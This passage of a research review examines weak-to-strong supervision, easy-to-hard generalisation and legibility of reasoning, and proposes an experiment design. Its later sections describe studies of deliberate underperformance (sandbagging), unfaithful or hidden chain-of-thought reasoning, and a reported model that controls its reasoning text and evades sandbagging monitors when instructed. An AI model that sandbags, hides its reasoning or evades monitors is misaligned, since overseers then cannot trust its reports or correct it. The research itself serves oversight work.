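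A high recovery percentage can also describe a small gain. If a model scores 50% untrained, 54% after training on hard questions and 53% after training on easy ones, training on easy questions recovers 75% of the improvement but adds only three percentage points.

### Evaluators trained on easy problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained evaluators as well as students. Judging a solution is often easier than writing one, so they expected an evaluator trained on easy problems to remain useful on hard ones. They treated difficulty levels 1 to 3 in MATH as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained the evaluators on easy problems to judge each step of a solution, its final answer, or both. The students were Llemma models with 7B and 34B parameters, which predate today's reasoning models and wrote fairly short solutions.

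The evaluators were good at choosing between solutions. The student generated many solutions to each problem, and each counted as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the evaluator's score. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34B model reached 52.5% on MATH-500, although neither its training data nor its evaluator's included solutions to hard problems. A model of the same size had reached at most 46.0% with an unweighted vote among 256 solutions. Weighting helped more on hard problems than on easy ones, and even a 7B evaluator improved the 34B student's results. In programming, an evaluator trained on introductory problems raised a 34B model's success rate on interview-level problems from 6.0% to 10.7% by picking the best of 16 programs.

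When the researchers used the evaluators as a source of rewards, the improvement on hard problems was much smaller. The published percentages imply that the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, which gives these results for the 7B model:

| Training | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy problems | 105 | 39 |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, with an answer key | 121 | 40 |
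| Then reinforcement learning on all problems, with the evaluator | 128 | 42 |
| Or preference training on easy problems, with the evaluator | 128 | 42 |
| Or preference training on all problems, with the evaluator | 118 | 28 |

(The evaluator was the only source of rewards for hard problems. Easy ones also had an answer key.)

Sun and colleagues emphasise the best overall score, 34.0%, which beat the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on problems of every difficulty level. But the model that scored 34.0% solved 26 more problems than fine-tuning alone, and 23 of those were easy. The gain of three hard problems could be due to chance.

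In the last row, adding hard problems to preference training made the student worse, especially on hard problems. The evaluator may have misjudged the hard solutions. Training an evaluator on correct easy solutions doesn't guarantee that it will judge hard ones correctly, so using it to supply rewards for hard problems risks reintroducing wrong labels.

The supervision on easy problems was also better than a weak supervisor could provide, because GPT-4 and ChatGPT, both far more capable than the students, wrote the solutions used for fine-tuning.

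### Hard for people and hard for models

School grades, chess ratings and the MATH levels all describe what people find hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured what models find hard instead. They collected the results of several thousand language models on six datasets and applied item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together:

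$$\text{chance of a correct answer} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance.

These ratings matched human ones poorly. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for the length of the answers in MATH, followed by 0.49 for how many steps a GSM8K solution takes. In MATH, the correlation with reasoning steps was −0.08. So a set of problems that people call hard may contain many that are easy for models, and success on it may not require much generalisation.

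Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. They improved less as the gap grew, and some became less accurate than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, a model trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups but got worse on the harder half. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training had almost no effect in any direction. On GSM8K, Qwen models generalised moderately well across difficulty levels, but Llama models mostly didn't.

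This result does not necessarily contradict Hase and colleagues, who compared easy training with hard training. Kordi and colleagues compared easy training with no training, and left out each student's score on its own training group because the training and test problems were the same. If training on hard problems would also have added little, easy training could have a small effect and still provide most of the gain available from hard training. Kordi and colleagues' groups were also small, with about 130 problems each for GSM8K and MATH, and the students had already learned to follow instructions. Both studies found that very large gaps in difficulty between training and test problems reduce the benefit.

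A more direct approach is to rate each problem by how often a particular model solves it, but this takes many attempts. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that labels based on 8 to 16 attempts per problem had an agreement of only 0.63 to 0.73, and estimated that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, which would make the problem look impossible for that model.

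### Reinforcement learning on easy problems

Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning seems to generalise better. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 problems below a set level of complexity and tested them on more complex ones, such as planning tasks with five steps instead of three. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, gave the best results on the harder problems. All the other training methods except plain supervised fine-tuning also helped.

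Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, measured how far such gains extend. They wrote programs that generate mathematics and logic problems at graded levels of complexity, and defined complexity differently for each type of problem, for example by the size of a matrix or the number of corners in a polygon. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2.

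At level 3, the results varied widely between tasks. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, the model started at about 30%. It gained 61 percentage points at the levels it had trained on and 53 on harder puzzles. In geometry, it started below 15% and gained 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 on harder problems.

The gains didn't continue to the highest levels. For problems about the greatest common divisor of two numbers, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10% but left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3%. Training on levels 1 to 4 also left it at 3%, even though the test problems were then only one level harder than the hardest training problems. The gap between training and test levels therefore can't fully explain the lack of improvement at level 5.

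In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), agents learned to play two puzzle games, Sokoban and Minesweeper, then faced versions with more boxes or more mines. Their success fell as the puzzles got harder. Agents trained with a method that encourages exploration still beat those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban puzzles and 5 points on the hardest Minesweeper ones. The choice of training method can therefore affect how well a model trained on easy problems does on hard ones.

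### Why easy problems may not be enough

Several studies of problem difficulty in RLVR suggest why the gains run out. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that easy and medium problems gave the largest and most reliable improvements, while very hard ones could damage abilities the model already had, for example by teaching it to skip necessary calculations. Inside the network, however, easy problems mainly strengthened features associated with answering directly and with basic calculation, and weakened those associated with deliberate reasoning. Medium problems strengthened both calculation and multi-step reasoning. A student trained only on problems its supervisor finds trivial might therefore learn to reason less, even though harder problems require more reasoning.

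*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training on a mixture of problems mostly improves results on the easier ones. Hard problems gave only modest gains overall but did the most to extend what the model could solve, although long training on them could make the model forget how to solve easy ones. This may explain why other researchers disagree about which problems are best for training. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, for example, found in 2025 that GRPO worked best on the hardest problems. According to the primacy-bias study, hard problems help most in subjects where the model starts out weak, and forgetting can hide the benefit in subjects it already knows well.

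*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which RLVR worked best at the edge of a model's competence, on problems it had neither mastered nor found impossible. This is a problem for weak supervision because a supervisor much less capable than its student can't label problems at that edge, only ones the student has mostly mastered. When all of the student's attempts at a problem succeed, GRPO provides no training signal.

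Even reliable rewards on hard problems may not help much. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems on which a model doesn't improve, even though it occasionally solves them and is rewarded for it. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* re-examined these problems and found that the model did improve, at about a third of the normal rate.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) takes problems that the model never solves, rewrites them in easier forms, and raises the difficulty as the model improves. Up to 18.9% of the hard training problems became solvable, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods. As a form of RLVR, it still needs a reliable way to check answers. A weak supervisor might be able to reorder or simplify problems, but it couldn't confirm that the student had solved the original ones.

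### Longer problems and new ideas

Some problems are hard only because they need more of the same steps. Suppose training on five-step problems makes a student more careful, so that its reliability on each step rises from 95% to 99%. If one mistake ruins a solution, its success on five-step problems rises from 77% to 95%. On 50-step problems it rises much more, from 8% to 61%, even though the student has only become more careful. If a problem needs an idea that the student doesn't have, being more careful won't help.

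*OMEGA* includes an example of each kind. One training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts. The solver can go through the cases according to how many Cs the word contains. The same method works with more letters but takes longer. A related test problem is to count the words of length *n* that can be made from *n* − 1 copies each of three different letters. Going through the cases quickly becomes unmanageable, but the solver can instead count all the words possible with unlimited copies and subtract those that use too many. There are 3<sup>*n*</sup> words in total, and only the three made of a single repeated letter use too many copies, so the answer is 3<sup>*n*</sup> − 3.

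After GRPO, accuracy on problems designed to need a new approach like this stayed near zero in most settings, even though the model had improved on the familiar versions. Accuracy rose by 10 points in one setting, but the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on a few variants. In another setting, which involved finding the rank of a matrix, the model solved 70% of the unfamiliar problems before GRPO. Training raised its accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar ones by 30. The model seems to have learned to apply the practised method even where it had previously used a better one.

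Combining two familiar skills was almost as difficult. Training raised accuracy on one type of polygon problem by nearly 70 points, from a starting point of 13%, but accuracy on problems that needed two separately trained skills usually rose by about 6 points or less. It didn't improve at all on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, which draws on both divisors and polynomial roots. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank or disappeared when the researchers replaced the skills with similar ones.

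Models can fail to generalise when a problem is presented differently, just as they can when it requires a new idea. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, the student models that had handled longer problems barely improved, and sometimes got worse, when the same procedure appeared in a different representation.

These negative results come from fairly small models, and an idea that is new to them may not be new to a larger one. A larger model may have seen the letter-counting shortcut many times in pretraining, in which case training on easy problems would only have to get the model to use it. The positive results are also uncertain. Some of the gains in *OMEGA* may not have come from what the easy problems taught, because the students were Qwen models, which can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random.

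A model's approach can also change as problems get longer. *OMEGA* examined wrong solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, to matrix problems of increasing size. The share of the model's text devoted to calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, and guesses about the answer took its place. The calculations it did make became more accurate. It failed partly because it calculated less, a habit that training on short problems might not reveal or correct.

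This distinction affects what counts as surpassing a supervisor. A supervisor that makes a mistake on 5% of its steps will solve only 8% of 50-step problems, so most of them will seem beyond its abilities. A student could solve many more of them just by making fewer mistakes, even if it knew nothing that its supervisor didn't.

### When the supervisor labels hard problems anyway

Easy-to-hard experiments assume that the supervisor can identify the problems beyond its ability and doesn't label them. Real supervisors often fail to do this, and even the filter network in *Trust Functions* mostly picked wrong answers on the hardest olympiad problems.

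Burns and colleagues point out that easy-to-hard training gives the student correct labels but questions that differ from those in the test, whereas weak-to-strong training may give it similar questions but many wrong labels. They did not know which design would be closer to the real case.

Success with correct labels on easy problems is weak evidence of how a student will do when the training data also includes confident wrong labels on hard ones. Suppose a supervisor solves every two-step problem correctly and misreads every eight-step problem in the same way. A student trained only on the two-step solutions might extend the correct method to longer problems. If it also trains on the supervisor's eight-step solutions, it earns the most reward by using the correct method on short problems and copying the misreading on long ones.

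Burns and colleagues tested a simple version of this on their yes-or-no language tasks by flipping the correct labels of the longest questions until the full set of labels was only as accurate as a small model's. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a small model's real mistakes.

Hase and colleagues also found that students did better on hard questions after training on easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong than after training on hard questions with 20% wrong. Each student trained on only one of these sets, so the experiment doesn't show whether a student that had learned a sound method from easy problems would keep using it once its supervisor began to mislabel hard ones.

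## Students whose reasoning the supervisor cannot follow or trust

A weak supervisor could let the student attempt problems that the supervisor cannot solve itself, and then judge the student's written reasoning. But the supervisor has to be able to follow that reasoning, and the reasoning may also need to be an accurate account of how the student reached its answer.

Whether the student reports its reasoning honestly matters less when the written argument is conclusive, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the student found it. But when a student recommends one research plan over another, its written reasons rarely settle the question, so the supervisor has to trust that those reasons are what led to the recommendation.

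### Measuring what a weak model can follow

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested legibility by having weak models finish the reasoning of stronger ones. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open reasoning models on problems from MATH, the science test GPQA, and the LSAT, the American law school admissions test. They gave the beginning of each correct chain to a weak model, which could write up to 1,024 more tokens before answering. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8B parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B.

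They repeated this with longer and longer beginnings, up to the whole chain. Their main score, transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy over all the beginnings. A chain scores about 20% if the weak model gets the right answer only after reading 80% of it, and about 70% if reading 30% is enough.

| Model | Average accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
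| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and its transfer utility. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last on transfer utility. They conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but is opaque to weak ones.

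The table supports a more cautious conclusion, that high accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee legibility but doesn't rule it out either. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate models and the three most legible, while the least legible model, Magistral Small, had middling accuracy. The correlation between the accuracy and legibility rankings is only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with 12 models. The published correlation's narrow margin of error, from −0.42 to −0.36, can't include the uncertainty from testing so few models.

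Models that wrote longer chains tended to be more useful to weak models, with a correlation of 0.68. Length predicted usefulness better than accuracy did. Chains averaged 686 tokens for Gemma 3 12B and 5,716 for OpenReasoning-32B. A long chain could score well for a trivial reason, such as stating the answer early and then rechecking it at length, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only chain beginnings that didn't yet contain the answer. The new ranking was similar to the original, with an average correlation of 0.84. The ranking also changed little when they used the other weak model.

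All of these scores come from problems that every strong model had solved, so they provide little evidence of how legible a model is when it is working at the limit of its abilities.

### Following a chain and judging it

A supervisor has to judge reasoning rather than continue it, so Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models whether each chain had reached the right answer. Some wrong chains contained natural mistakes, on problems most of the strong models had failed. In others, a larger model had inserted an error midway and carried it through to the end.

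In mathematics, weak models were better at judging the more legible reasoners. The researchers scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge catches most of the wrong chains and raises few false alarms. On natural mistakes, Phi-3-Mini scored 0.85 when judging DeepSeek-R1 and 0.80 for Kimi K2, but only 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B. It scored 0.83 for GPT-OSS-120B when the errors had been inserted. A supervisor that does well on inserted errors may therefore do much worse on the mistakes a strong model makes on its own.

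The benefit was smaller on the LSAT, where weak models raised fewer false alarms about legible chains but didn't catch more errors. On GPQA, legibility made no difference once the researchers accounted for length. Their explanation is that a weak model can recheck a line of algebra but may never have learned the facts that a chemistry argument depends on.

Writing out more steps helps a weak supervisor with a problem that is too long for it but made of steps it can check. It doesn't help much if the supervisor can't tell whether an individual step is true, and this is the main limit on how much a legible chain can help.

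Ordinary training also provides little incentive for legible reasoning. RLVR rewards only the final answer. The researchers also tested three reward models and found that, among correct solutions, their scores had almost no correlation with transfer utility. A student trained against one of them would earn little or no extra reward for making its reasoning easier for a weaker model to use.

### Training a student to be checkable

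OpenAI tried rewarding legibility directly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely to answer grade-school mathematics problems correctly. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

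The researchers then set up a game between this model (the prover) and a much smaller verifier. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. In each round, the researchers first train a verifier on solutions from earlier rounds to score correct solutions above wrong ones, then train the prover against that verifier.

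The reward that worked best takes correctness into account only when the verifier finds a solution more convincing than average. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier's scores, measured from their average, are 3, 2, −1 and −4. If the first solution is correct, it receives a reward of 3. If the second is wrong, it receives −2. The other two each receive −1, even if they are correct, because they scored below average.

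Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, although the prover solved many more problems. The prover was still less accurate than the version trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

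Solutions written for a small verifier also became clearer to people, which is the most useful result for weak supervision. However, people also found the sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds, though that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The method worked only when the gap between the two models was neither too large nor too small. Results were similar when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check the work, though they couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. The method also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover, because the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds.

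The game also depends on correct answers, both to train the verifier and to decide which of the prover's solutions to reward, so a weak supervisor could use it only on problems it can solve. The experiment used only grade-school mathematics and didn't test whether a student would still write clearly on harder problems.

### Criticism from a weaker model

A supervisor that can't judge a whole solution may still be able to give useful feedback on it, for example that the student has ignored one of the conditions in the question. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is easier than labelling or judging. The critic only has to point the student in a helpful direction, and the student can use its own knowledge to do the rest.

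The first experiments involved no training. The strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. With Phi-4-mini as the critic, Phi-4 14B's single-attempt accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Another experiment used two models in their long-reasoning mode on 60 AIME problems. Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% of these alone, but its criticism raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, or from 43 problems to 45.

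The gains look larger with more attempts, and the researchers used these runs to test whether the quality of the criticism mattered. For each question, they picked one critique and reused it for every attempt. A "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, where such a critique existed, and a "worst" critique had done the opposite. The figures show how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct:

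| Criticism | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A fresh critique for each attempt | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Best critique, reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Random critique, reused | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Worst critique, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On IFEval, even the worst critiques raised the score by ten points over no criticism. Most of the improvement there probably came from the second try rather than from what the critic wrote. A fair control would let the student revise its answer without a critique, or after criticising itself, but Jin and colleagues report neither.

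The content of the criticism mattered more on GPQA, but each question has four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. Criticism could therefore raise the score simply by making the student change its answer more often. The comparison also unfairly favoured the best critiques, because the researchers had selected them for having led to the right answer to the same question.

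### Turning criticism into training

Jin and colleagues then used a method called on-policy critique distillation to train the student. In each round, the student writes eight answers to a question, the weak model criticises each answer, and the student revises the answer. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness.

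The student doesn't train on the revised answer. Instead, the method goes back to the original answer and compares the student's predictions for each token with and without the critique in view. Training moves the predictions made without the critique towards those made with it:

$$L = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\,p(\cdot \mid \text{question},\, y_{<t})\ \|\ p(\cdot \mid \text{question},\, \text{critique},\, y_{<t})\,\big)$$

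Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the original answer before token $t$, and KL is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the student gives a 70% probability to applying a formula that holds only at constant pressure. If a reminder to check the conditions lowers this to 20%, training pushes the student towards 20% even without the reminder. The student then writes new answers with new mistakes, and the critic comments on those.

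In the reasoning experiment, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the critic was Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained on 129 GPQA questions, and the researchers tested the student on another 121. Its average accuracy started at 38.2%, peaked at 42.7% in the sixth of ten epochs and ended at 39.3%. That is a gain of about five questions at the peak and about one by the end. The peak probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers identified it from results on the test questions. The training loss rose throughout, from 4.1 to 16.1.

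The method worked better for following instructions. With a fine-tuned Phi-4-mini as critic, Phi-4 14B rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval and was still at 68.7% when training ended.

Neither experiment compares the method with another way of training the same student, and the filter uses an answer key to check each revised answer. The results therefore don't show that a weak critic adds any benefit beyond the answer key, or that its criticism would help without one.

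A critic from the student's own model family, like those in these experiments, may also share its blind spots. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that small and large models from the same family make similar kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. It used this similarity by showing large models examples of small models' errors, with comments by GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 59.2% on five mathematics tests with these examples and 56.3% with five correct examples. The small models supplied only the mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have recognised what was wrong.

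### A student that deliberately underperforms

So far the student has been trying to get the right answer. A weak supervisor may be unable to tell when a student is instead sandbagging, because a deliberately poor answer to a very hard problem can look much like an honest failure.

Ryd and colleagues, from the MATS research programme, Redwood Research, Oxford and Anthropic, studied whether weak supervision can undo this. The details come from a press account, The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally ...*. One team altered the student, gpt-oss-120b, so that it deliberately gave wrong answers. Another team tried to restore its performance in olympiad mathematics, science and programming, using only much weaker supervisors, GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 8B, and ten examples with verified answers.

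| Training | Share of original performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the weak supervisor's answers | 85–94% |
| The same in mathematics, with a supervisor at the level of Llama 3.1 8B | 40% |
| Fine-tuning on the ten verified examples | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, in mathematics | Almost none |
| Fine-tuning on weak answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning alone raised the rewards but not accuracy. Accuracy rose when fine-tuning came first, apparently because it got the student to attempt correct answers again, which the later training could then reinforce. The two stages together worked even with the weaker supervisor.

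The percentages compare the student's performance with its own earlier performance, not its supervisor's, so they are not PGRs. But gpt-oss-120b is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, so a student that regained 88% of its ability in olympiad mathematics almost certainly finished well ahead of its supervisor. This is therefore probably weak-to-strong generalisation in the modest sense.

It is also an unusually pure case of elicitation. The student could already do the work before the first team altered it, and the second team restored that ability. Nothing in the reported results suggests that the student learned to solve problems the original model couldn't. Fine-tuning on the ten verified examples alone recovered most of the student's performance, and ten examples can't teach olympiad mathematics. A cooperative student that learns from a weak model's solutions has no hidden ability to recover,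 so it has less to gain from this kind of training.

The result depended on the student being unable to tell training from deployment. When the researchers gave it clues about which was which, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. The Decoder also notes that underperformance that researchers add through narrow training may be easier to remove than a tendency a model develops by itself. The tasks were also short, and a long project would offer more chances to underperform on purpose without being noticed.

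This makes failures on hard problems ambiguous when researchers measure weak-to-strong generalisation. A student that fails them after training by a weak supervisor may lack the ability or may be withholding it. Researchers can't tell which from its score before that training, since it could have been withholding ability then too.

### Whether the chain is honest

Reading the student's chain of thought may not resolve that ambiguity, because a readable chain can mislead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra tokens to compute the answer, while the text describes something else. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

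Each possibility needs its own test. Researchers can test for justifications written after the answer was reached by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the chain mentions using it. They can alter or remove parts of the chain to see whether the answer depends on them. They can also paraphrase the chain, and a drop in performance would suggest that the exact wording carried hidden information. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026 and found that none of them reports a full set of such tests.

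The most detailed recent evidence is in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published in September with its most capable broadly released model. OpenAI had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read Astra's chains of thought and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. At most chain lengths, Astra's chains revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's own.

Much of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and the difference mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. In a few tests it remained. In one set of health questions, for example, a change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but its chains gave reasons that appeared to have nothing to do with the change. (Its final answers did acknowledge the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's.)

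Astra also relies less on its chain of thought. With reasoning switched off, it could do far more than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task it can manage this way, measured by how long people take, may have grown about tenfold. This makes supervision harder for a weak supervisor even if the student is honest, because nobody can check steps that the student no longer writes down.

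Astra also has more control over what its chain contains. In one set of tests, OpenAI told models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Among chains of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the rule in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. When Astra was asked not to think about a history question while answering it, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain and still gave the right answer.

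A model that can control its chain of thought won't necessarily use that ability to deceive. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter statement released the same day, stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed Astra to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But when told to sandbag, it could evade monitors built to detect sandbagging. Reading the chain is therefore not a dependable way to tell whether a model like this is doing its best.

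More encouragingly for hard problems, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside text about something else. This suggests that the chain is most informative on problems the student can't solve without it, though the range of such problems is shrinking as models do more in a single pass.

These tests probably overstate how well a weak supervisor would do. The monitor was nearly as capable as the model it was reading, and it was looking for misbehaviour, which can be easier to recognise than a subtle mistake in an argument. OpenAI also found that monitors caught sabotage much better when they could see the model's actions. A student solving a mathematics problem may take no actions, which leaves its supervisor with only the chain and the answer.

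Other developers report similar difficulties. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although the model's chains of thought remain legible, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models.

### The risk of rewarding good-looking reasoning

Using the chain as a training signal could make it less faithful. Davies and Bearman warn that if training penalises particular content in the chain, a model may learn to leave that content out while behaving as before. A weak supervisor that rewards reasoning it finds convincing would create a similar pressure, because the student could raise its reward either by reasoning better or by writing whatever convinces the supervisor. In the experiments with unreliable rewards, unfaithful reasoning in mathematics accompanied poor generalisation even though the rewards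 didn't depend on the reasoning.

Avoiding such rewards may not be enough to keep chains of thought trustworthy. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chains of thought, yet Astra became better able to control them during reinforcement learning. The company is still investigating why.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the chain of thought from the proof of correctness. The student would reason in any style, then write a solution for the supervisor to check. Training could reward the solution for being clear without applying that reward to the chain, and the student might avoid some of the legibility tax because it wouldn't have to reason in a style that suits a weaker reader. The supervisor could still read the chain for signs of sandbagging, but could not reward or correct the reasoning in it.

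## Experiments that would answer the question

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has called for research close to what is needed here. In *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of an agenda for outside researchers, AISI asks for weak-to-strong methods that can provide a training signal on "long-horizon or otherwise hard-to-supervise tasks". In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, it asks for experimental tests of weak-to-strong supervision and for settings that work with small student models, because methods for overseeing capable models have often shown an effect only with very large models.

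AISI doesn't specify an experiment, so the design here is a proposal. Its aim, its small student and two checks for students that hold back their abilities come from AISI's agenda. The combination of conditions, the grouping of problems and the rules for interpreting the results are new.

### Problems the supervisor can't solve or check

The study needs problems that the researchers can grade but the supervisor can't, and a computer program can generate them. For example, one problem might be to find a three-digit number that is divisible by 7 and whose digits add up to 15. Finding one takes some searching, but anyone who can divide by 7 can check that 168 works. Another problem might be to count all such numbers. The answer is ten, and the obvious way to check it is to repeat the whole count. The program can make either kind of problem harder by adding conditions, and it can find the right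 answer by trying every number. When the problem is to find a number, the program would add conditions until only one fits.

Before any student trains, the researchers would measure the supervisor on 1,000 problems of each type and size, then sort the types into three bands:

- **Solvable:** the supervisor gets at least half of the problems right.
- **Check-only:** it solves fewer than 1%, but when it sees a correct solution and a wrong one side by side, it picks the correct one at least 90% of the time.
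- **Uncheckable:** it solves fewer than 1%, and picks the correct solution between 45% and 55% of the time.

Types that fall between these bands would be useful for training but not for the main test. Sorting by type means the researchers don't need hundreds of attempts at every problem, but a hard type may still include a few easy problems. For the final test, they would give the supervisor 256 attempts at each check-only or uncheckable problem and remove any it solves. If the supervisor fails all 256 attempts at a problem, its true success rate on that problem is probably below about 1.2%.

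The wrong solutions in the checking test should be the student's own mistakes, because Roytburg and colleagues found that a weak judge can be much better at catching errors that researchers insert than errors that a model makes itself. The researchers should also repeat the test after training, because some uncheckable problems may have become check-only if the student has learned to write more clearly.

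One type of puzzle isn't enough to support a general conclusion, so the student could also trace short programs in an invented programming language. The experiment could also use the computer-generated graph puzzles from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, because only the larger models solved any of them.

### Eighteen combinations

The supervisor could have 1B to 2B parameters and the student about 8B. Wen and colleagues chose their pair because the gap between the models was large, the supervisor did better than guessing, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. This study would also need a ceiling model that solves perhaps 30% of the uncheckable problems when it can reason at length, because a weak supervisor can't be expected to help a student solve problems that correct supervision doesn't help it solve.

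Three versions of the student would start from the same pretrained model. The direct student answers in a single forward pass, so each answer should fit in one token. The chain student writes a chain of thought before it answers but has had no reinforcement learning. The reasoning student also writes a chain of thought, and has already had reinforcement learning on unrelated puzzles with an answer key.

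The supervisor would train each student in one of three ways:

- **Labels.** The supervisor gives one answer to each training problem. The direct student learns to predict that answer. The other two write several solutions and train on the ones that reach it.
- **Full solutions.** The supervisor writes out its working and the students learn to reproduce it. The direct student also practises giving the supervisor's answers alone, since it must answer at once in the test.
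- **Rewards.** The supervisor accepts or rejects each of the student's attempts, and GRPO reinforces the accepted ones. It sees the working as well as the answer, except when it judges the direct student.

Finally, the supervisor's errors would be either random or systematic. Suppose the question about multiples of 7 adds that the number must be even. The right count falls to five, but a supervisor that ignores the last condition still answers ten. In the systematic version, every error would come from ignoring the last condition on a recognisable kind of problem, so a student could learn the pattern. In the random version, each error would come from a slip at a randomly chosen step. A supervisor that gives rewards would either accept solutions that ignore the last condition or make the same number of wrong decisions at random.

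The two versions should have the same error rate in each band, not just overall. If a supervisor was wrong 40% of the time and the researchers spread its errors evenly, it would answer 60% of the uncheckable problems correctly. No real supervisor could do that, and a student that learned from those answers wouldn't be generalising beyond its supervisor.

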